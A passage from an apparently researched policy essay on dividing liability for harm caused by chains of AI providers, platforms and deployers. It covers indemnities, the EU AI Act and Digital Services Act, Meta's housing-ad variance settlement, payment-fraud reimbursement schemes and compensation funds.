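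The argument for making the deployer liable is that only the deployer knows the context. If the problem affects only 50 diet apps, separate filters would cost $500,000 in total, while a fix by the provider would cost $2 million. The two costs are equal at 200 apps. A general fix can also make the model less useful for other purposes. Potassium chloride is a useful salt substitute for many people, and a model that refused to mention it would be less helpful to a cook or a chemistry teacher.

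*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that companies further up the chain have found. This weakens the case for placing all the liability at one end, because neither a startup nor its provider can guard against a risk that only the other knows about.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and registering which company controls each one. If a layer failed, the company in control of it would be liable. This would help with a defective model and make it much easier for victims to find the right defendant. But when systems that each work properly cause harm in combination, no layer has failed, so the register would list the companies involved without settling which of them is liable.

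In a report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposes a more flexible approach. By default, companies along the chain would share responsibility if they were at fault. Victims would have better access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof, and stricter liability would apply in some cases. This seems sensible because a court can consider what each company knew. A provider that had received hundreds of complaints about potassium would bear a large share, as would a startup that had ignored the provider's warning not to use the model for medical advice. But a provider should not be able to escape responsibility just by listing every possible misuse. The European Law Institute points out that, under European product rules, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

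The case for holding a provider liable is strongest when it hosts the model and many customers report the same recurring fault, and weakest when a customer has downloaded the model and retrained it for an unusual purpose.

### Moving the cost by contract

Companies can change who ultimately bears a loss with an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover what another has to pay. Suppose a court orders the model provider to pay the diet app's user €100,000, and the startup has agreed to indemnify the provider. The user collects from the provider, which then claims that amount from the startup. If the startup has only €20,000, the provider bears the remaining €80,000.

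The new Product Liability Directive only partly limits such contracts. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a clause in the diet app's terms excluding liability for illness would not bind the user. Companies can still use contracts to shift the cost among themselves. For example, the directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied defective software, which lets small suppliers sell to large manufacturers without risking ruin.

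These protections apply only to the kinds of harm the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive does not cover lost money, so it would not prevent this, but contract or consumer protection law might.

An indemnity can weaken a provider's incentive to take care. If every customer promises to cover the provider's liability, and can afford to, the provider saves nothing in damages by making its model safer. In theory, customers would then insist on a lower price for a riskier model, which would restore the incentive. Tsoy's model of a provider bargaining with several firms gave a similar result. But this requires customers who can judge the risk and negotiate, and a startup that accepts a large provider's standard terms can do little of either.

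Indemnities can also encourage care if they come with conditions. In 2023 Microsoft promised to cover business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools, provided they used the tools' built-in safety features. A model provider could similarly cover the startup for claims over health advice, provided the app asks users about illnesses and passes the answers to the model. The provider would then pay for its model's failures, and the startup would have a reason to supply the context that only it has.

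All of this works only between companies that have a contract and can pay. In the investment ad case, the advertiser could not pay on an indemnity because it no longer exists. The model provider and the platform probably have no contract with each other covering the campaign, so they would have to ask a court to divide the loss between them.

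## Safety duties set in advance and funds for untraceable harm

A court can divide a loss only after someone has suffered it, noticed it and sued. Lawmakers can act earlier by telling companies which precautions to take. They can also set up a fund to pay people whose losses nobody can trace to a particular company.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the choice between safety rules and lawsuits depends on four things: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

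A company tends to know better than a regulator what its product can do and what a precaution would cost, and a regulator that orders the wrong precaution wastes money. This is usually a reason to prefer liability to safety duties set in advance, but it is weaker for emergent harm, because no company sees the whole chain. A regulator understands each system less well, but lawmakers can give it the power to demand records from all four companies.

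A rule also sets out which checks each company must do. Under liability, the model provider has to guess how a court would divide those checks between it and a platform it may never have dealt with.

Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits here because companies may be unable to pay damages and many victims never sue. An advertiser that plans to close, for example, has little reason to worry about damages. In the earlier example of three companies that could each check a campaign, the model provider could spend 12 to prevent 48 of harm. If it were liable for all the harm but only one victim in five sued, the check would save it an average of 9.6 in damages, so it would not run the check. The check pays for itself only if victims recover at least a quarter of their total losses. A court could award each successful victim five times the loss to make up for the victims who did not sue, but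 it would need to know how many there were, and the company would need enough money to pay.

Some harms lead to almost no lawsuits. A woman who never sees a job ad does not know she missed it, let alone that a platform's prediction was the reason.

Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator also has to supervise harmless campaigns. With millions of ads to supervise, this cost favors rules that software can check.

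In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself and that using both is generally better. If so, a company that follows the rules should still be liable for carelessness the rules did not cover, because otherwise it would have no reason to address risks the regulator missed.

### Duties by role in the AI Act

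The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives different duties to companies at different points in the chain, such as the developer of a general model, a software firm that uses the model to build a program for screening job applicants, and an employer that uses the program.

| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the general model | Document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do; for the most advanced models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks |
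| System provider | The software firm | Manage risks throughout the system's life, make it accurate and robust, allow for human oversight, check that it complies before selling it |
| Deployer | The employer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs |

The duties listed for the software firm and the employer apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or employment. The employment category expressly includes systems for placing targeted job ads, which Colorado's law appears to leave out. The list does not include systems for advertising investments.

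The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation in a way that distorts their behavior and is likely to cause them significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended that effect, so it could conceivably cover a platform whose system steers misleading investment ads to people in financial trouble. But under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and a platform would probably rely on that if the advertised fund was lawful.

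Companies do not have to follow the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer becomes a provider if it buys a general writing assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants. The same rule applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

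The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out what the original provider must give the new one in such cases: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

That exception is fair to a company whose customer ignores its instructions, but it also gives every provider a reason to include such a statement. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would limit a similar tactic. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the provider of a general-purpose system could not avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer alone if its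 other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. This requirement does not cover companies that have no contract with each other, such as the model provider and the ad exchange.

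### What tests of single systems miss

In the lawful version of the investment ad, every company could pass a test of its own system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that groups of AI agents may behave harmfully in ways that each agent's known properties do not predict. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* also cites 2019 research showing that fair components can add up to an unfair system.

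The AI Act partly addresses interactions by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their contact with people or other systems. A voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models calls for testing models inside larger systems and lists collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems as sources of risk. But a provider can test only the combinations it can foresee and reproduce. To find the problem with the investment ad, the model provider would need to run its text through something like the platform's auction, with realistic users and rival bidders.

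Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's division of roles does not work here, because the companies with formal duties often lack the information to carry them out. Companies that make tools for AI agents may have no role under the Act. As a start, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report.

The AI Office may be well placed for this. The 2026 amendments make it the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. It also oversees providers of general-purpose models, so it could compare what a model provider and a platform each know. It is less clear whether it has the staff to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, that it has many other tasks, and that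 it pays far less than AI companies.

The Act also gives individuals no right to sue under it. Someone harmed by an unlawful system can complain to the authorities, but can claim compensation only under another law.

### Assessing the whole service

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create. They must do this at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, including consumer protection. The assessment must cover the platform's systems for selecting and showing ads, and how other people might manipulate the service.

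A platform following these rules properly could catch the problem with the investment ad by noticing that its testing system keeps moving budgets toward exaggerated claims. It would not have to show that the model, the advertiser or the auction was defective. It could then cap how fast budgets move or check the winning versions before showing them widely. The platform must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit each year.

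However, the duty covers only the platform's own service, so the model provider and an independent ad exchange do not have to assess what they contribute, and the platform may be unable to find out. The platform also writes its own assessment, and the law sets no numerical limit on harms such as scam ads. The Commission and Meta can therefore disagree about whether Meta's measures were adequate even if they agree on the facts.

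### Meta's housing ads

A US settlement, by contrast, set numerical requirements. In June 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over discrimination in housing ads, including the kind of skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues had measured in 2019. Meta agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, with court oversight until June 2026. It later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads.

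The system compares two audiences. One is the eligible audience, meaning everyone the advertiser allowed who had recently seen any ad on Meta's services. The other is the audience that actually saw the ad. For gender, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (difference in men's share + difference in women's share)

Each group's share is its share of ad showings. If men received 50% of all recent ad showings in the eligible audience but only 40% of the showings of a housing ad, the shares for men and women each differ by 10 percentage points, and the variance is 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's showings from women to men. The calculation for race works the same way with four groups. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

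When an ad's variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. In the earlier example, the ad had a total value of 7 cents, with 5 from the bid and the predicted chance of a response and 2 from quality. It won showings to men, where the best rival had 6 cents, and lost showings to women, where the best rival had 8. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25 for women, the 5 cents becomes 6.25, the total rises to 8.25, and the ad wins those showings too.

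But those showings cost more. If the advertiser pays just enough to match the best rival, a showing to a man costs 4 cents and a showing to a woman costs 6. A $60 budget that used to buy 1,500 showings, all to men, now buys 600 to men and 600 to women.

The real system is less direct, because it does not receive each person's race or gender. Software trained on past data uses the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict whether raising or lowering the bid would help. Advertisers cannot see any part of this process.

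#### What the system achieved

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested the system in 36 experiments. Each experiment ran the same ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20. One copy was labeled as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and the other was left unlabeled. Meta does not allow unlabeled housing ads, so the experiments used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each audience contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's voter records.

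In all 18 tests, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

These results probably make the system look somewhat more effective than it is. The researchers did not know Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Still, the change in racial variance was large and consistent.

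The findings on cost do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The researchers showed the two copies of each ad to separate audiences so that the copies would not compete with each other. Rival bids could therefore have differed between the copies, but the researchers repeated every test on three audiences.

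The researchers also looked at each group separately for the hair product, which they had expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. This is called leveling down, and the settlement allowed it. Suppose an ad gets 900 showings to men and 600 to women. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, cutting the men's showings to 600 brings the variance to zero, but no additional woman sees the ad.

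The voluntary extension to job and credit ads seemed to do much less. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. Meta had promised the Justice Department specific results only for housing.

#### What the settlement measured

The settlement measured variance by how many times an ad was shown, rather than how many people saw it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad has zero variance when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The researchers would instead count how many different people saw the ad.

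The settlement also counted every ad equally once it had at least 300 showings. For ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance by race to 10% or less in 81% of cases, and it could choose which 19% to leave out. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used because Meta publishes data on them, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. The researchers had no evidence that Meta left out the largest housing ads on purpose, but the target would have allowed it. Separate targets for large and small campaigns would close this gap.

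An outside firm checked Meta's compliance, but it worked from totals Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no cost information, so it could not have discovered that advertisers were paying more.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. They do not offer it as a complete solution, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and most advertisers do not know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. But the result shows that reducing the skew did not have to cost advertisers as much as it did. The researchers also suggest forbidding any drop in total showings and making Meta bear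 some of the cost.

The settlement has an advantage over most of the liability rules because nobody had to work out how much bids, pictures and predictions each contributed. It limited their combined result and made Meta, which could change that result, responsible for meeting the limit. Meta then fixed what the settlement measured, and advertisers paid much of the cost.

A regulator could try something similar for misleading investment ads. In the example, the misleading versions made up 2% of the ads but received nearly all the showings. A rule could limit the gap between those two shares. Someone would first have to judge which versions were misleading. That is harder than counting men and women, but reviewing a random sample from the largest campaigns might be enough.

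### Sharing the loss from payment fraud

Payment fraud also passes through a chain of companies. A scammer might reach the victim through an ad or a text message, and the money then moves from the victim's bank to an account at another bank. Some governments have written rules that specify in advance which of these companies pays.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into making domestic transfers. The victim's bank normally pays within five working days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money then reimburses it for half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and owes nothing if the victim was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to someone whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

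The equal split applies regardless of which bank was more careless, so the victim is paid quickly instead of waiting while the banks argue. It also gives a reason to act to the receiving bank, which can often spot an account that scammers use to collect money. But a bank that spends £100 to prevent £150 of fraud saves itself only £75, the weakness of equal shares that Cooter and Porat described.

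The scheme's early results were good for victims but less clear for prevention. In the first nine months, banks returned nearly 90% of the money in claims the scheme covered. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted fewer cases of this type of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but total losses rose by about 12%. The fall in cases is some evidence that guaranteed refunds did not make customers careless, as some had feared. However, the loss figure includes losses outside the scheme, and there is no comparison group for estimating what would have happened without it.

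The platforms pay nothing under the British rule, although UK Finance has found that about 70% of these cases start online.

Singapore assigns the loss by checking the companies in a fixed order. Under a framework in force since December 2024, banks must, among other duties, send immediate payment alerts and block risky transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token. Phone companies must filter out texts with known malicious links. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

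This avoids dividing fault into percentages, and each company knows exactly what it has to do. But under this order, a phone company escapes liability whenever the bank also failed, so it has less reason to be careful if it expects banks to be careless. The framework also covers only payments that a scammer made after stealing the victim's login details through a fake website or message, not payments the victim approved. In Singapore, most scam victims transfer the money themselves, so national figures on scam losses are a poor measure of whether the framework works.

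In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed on new payment rules that will make online platforms liable for some fraud losses. A bank will have to refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as the bank, and will also be liable for fraud losses if it lacked adequate safeguards. A platform will have to repay the bank if the fraud began with content that the platform knew about but did not remove. Very large platforms and search engines will also have to check that companies advertising financial services have permission to offer them. The rules will apply only after a transition period, so there are no results yet.

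Suppose a victim sees a fake investment ad and transfers 10,000 to the scammer in the local currency.

| Scheme | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Britain | The two banks, half each, apart from up to £100 |
| Singapore | The victim, who approved the payment |
| European Union | The victim's bank if its safeguards were inadequate, with repayment from the platform if it knew about the ad and left it up; otherwise the victim |

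The European rule deals with one of Shavell's conditions, the chance that nobody sues. A single victim may not know which ad account was responsible or be able to afford a lawyer. But a bank may have refunded hundreds of victims of the same ad, and it has records, lawyers and a reason to claim the money back.

The requirement that the platform knew about the ad is a weakness. Finanzfluss, the German company that won its case against Meta, found new fakes almost every day. If each one needs a separate report, a platform could react promptly to every report and owe the banks nothing. The control test that the Frankfurt court applied to Meta is stricter.

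None of these schemes would help investors in the lawful fund, because there was no fraud. Lawmakers could extend Singapore's method to that case by giving duties to the platform, the advertiser, the model provider and the exchange, then checking in order whether each had met them. That would help the investors if one of the four had skipped a required check. If all four had met their duties and the combination still caused harm, the investors would bear the whole loss.

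### Funds for harm that nobody can trace

A compensation fund could pay victims when their harm can't be traced to a responsible party. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests three American models for AI supply chains: the Superfund program for polluted land, the vaccine injury program and the insurance pool for nuclear power.

Superfund is mainly meant to make polluters pay. It describes a system in which each contributor owes its share unless it can show otherwise, but American courts have usually been stricter, and a contributor can owe the entire cost unless it proves that the damage can be divided. Two railways proved this in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). They had owned 19% of a polluted site for about 45% of the time it operated, and two chemicals found on their part accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. These figures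 multiply to roughly 6%. The trial judge added a margin for error and set their share at 9%, which the Supreme Court accepted. An advertising platform could make a similar rough calculation from the share of a campaign's ads that it showed, but this would miss any harm caused by the systems acting in combination.

Superfund addresses untraceable harm through its fund, which pays for cleanups when no responsible company exists or can pay. Taxes on chemicals and oil originally financed much of the fund. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995 and did not restore them until 2021 and 2022, so ordinary taxpayers took on more of the cost in the meantime. A fund for AI harm could lose its income in the same way.

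The vaccine program is closer to what the investors need. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The government publishes a table of injuries and time limits, and someone who suffers a listed injury within its time limit does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government can still show that something else did. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

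A compensation fund for misleading ads could use a similar presumption. It might cover anyone who saw an ad that a regulator later found misleading and who invested in the advertised fund within 30 days. The platform's records could confirm who saw the ad. Some of these people would have invested anyway, so the compensation fund could pay part of each loss. In the earlier campaign, 100 investors lost $1,000 each, and 70 of them would not have invested without the platform's targeting, but nobody could tell which 70. Paying each investor $700 would cost $70,000, which equals the loss that the targeting caused, though those 70 would get too little and the other 30 too much.

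A fund would be less useful for skewed job ads, since nobody can say which of the women who missed an ad would have got the job. For that kind of harm, a limit on the skew seems more promising than compensation.

#### Who would pay in

The simplest source of money for the fund would be a small charge on advertising in risky categories such as investments, which the platform would collect with the price of the ad. Honest advertisers would then pay for harm caused by misleading ones. Charging the platforms and exchanges directly would put the cost on companies that can change how ads spread, although they would probably pass some of it on. A model provider has a weaker connection to any one campaign, so a charge on all its revenue would be hard to justify. It could instead pay a smaller amount based on its sales to advertising businesses.

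*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) argues that lawsuits should remain the main incentive where they work, and that a tax should cover only the harm over which nobody sues. If a platform's investment ads cause $100 million of wrongful losses a year and lawsuits recover $30 million, the platform should contribute the remaining $70 million. Charging it the full $100 million would make it pay twice for $30 million of the harm.

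#### Whether pooling makes companies careless

The main objection to a fund is that each company pays for everyone's harm and so has little reason to reduce its own. Suppose ten platforms of equal size each cause $10 million of untraceable harm a year and share the cost equally. One platform could spend $2 million on better checks and prevent $4 million of harm. Its contribution would fall by only $400,000, so it would not run the checks.

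Insurers usually deal with this by charging more to customers with a bad record of claims. That is difficult here because the fund covers losses that nobody can trace to a company. Contributions would have to depend on something the fund could measure directly, such as how a platform performed when outside researchers placed test ads, or how many of its financial advertisers it had verified. The platform in the example would run its checks if they improved its score enough to cut its contribution by more than $2 million. It would also have a reason to improve the score in ways that helped no one, as the housing settlement allowed Meta to do.

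American nuclear reactor operators buy ordinary insurance and must also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any operator's plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Since 1979 they have supported an industry body that inspects their plants. A few dozen operators can monitor each other this way. The largest advertising platforms might also be able to, if competition law and trade secrets allowed them to share enough information, but their millions of advertisers are too numerous to do so.

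*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* treats such funds as an addition to liability for fault, which would limit the damage to companies' incentive to be careful. The fund could pay victims quickly and then sue any company later found to have been careless. The vaccine program gives up much of that incentive because it protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Congress accepted this in 1986 because manufacturers were leaving the market and children needed the vaccines. The same argument would be harder to make for ads that promote risky investments.
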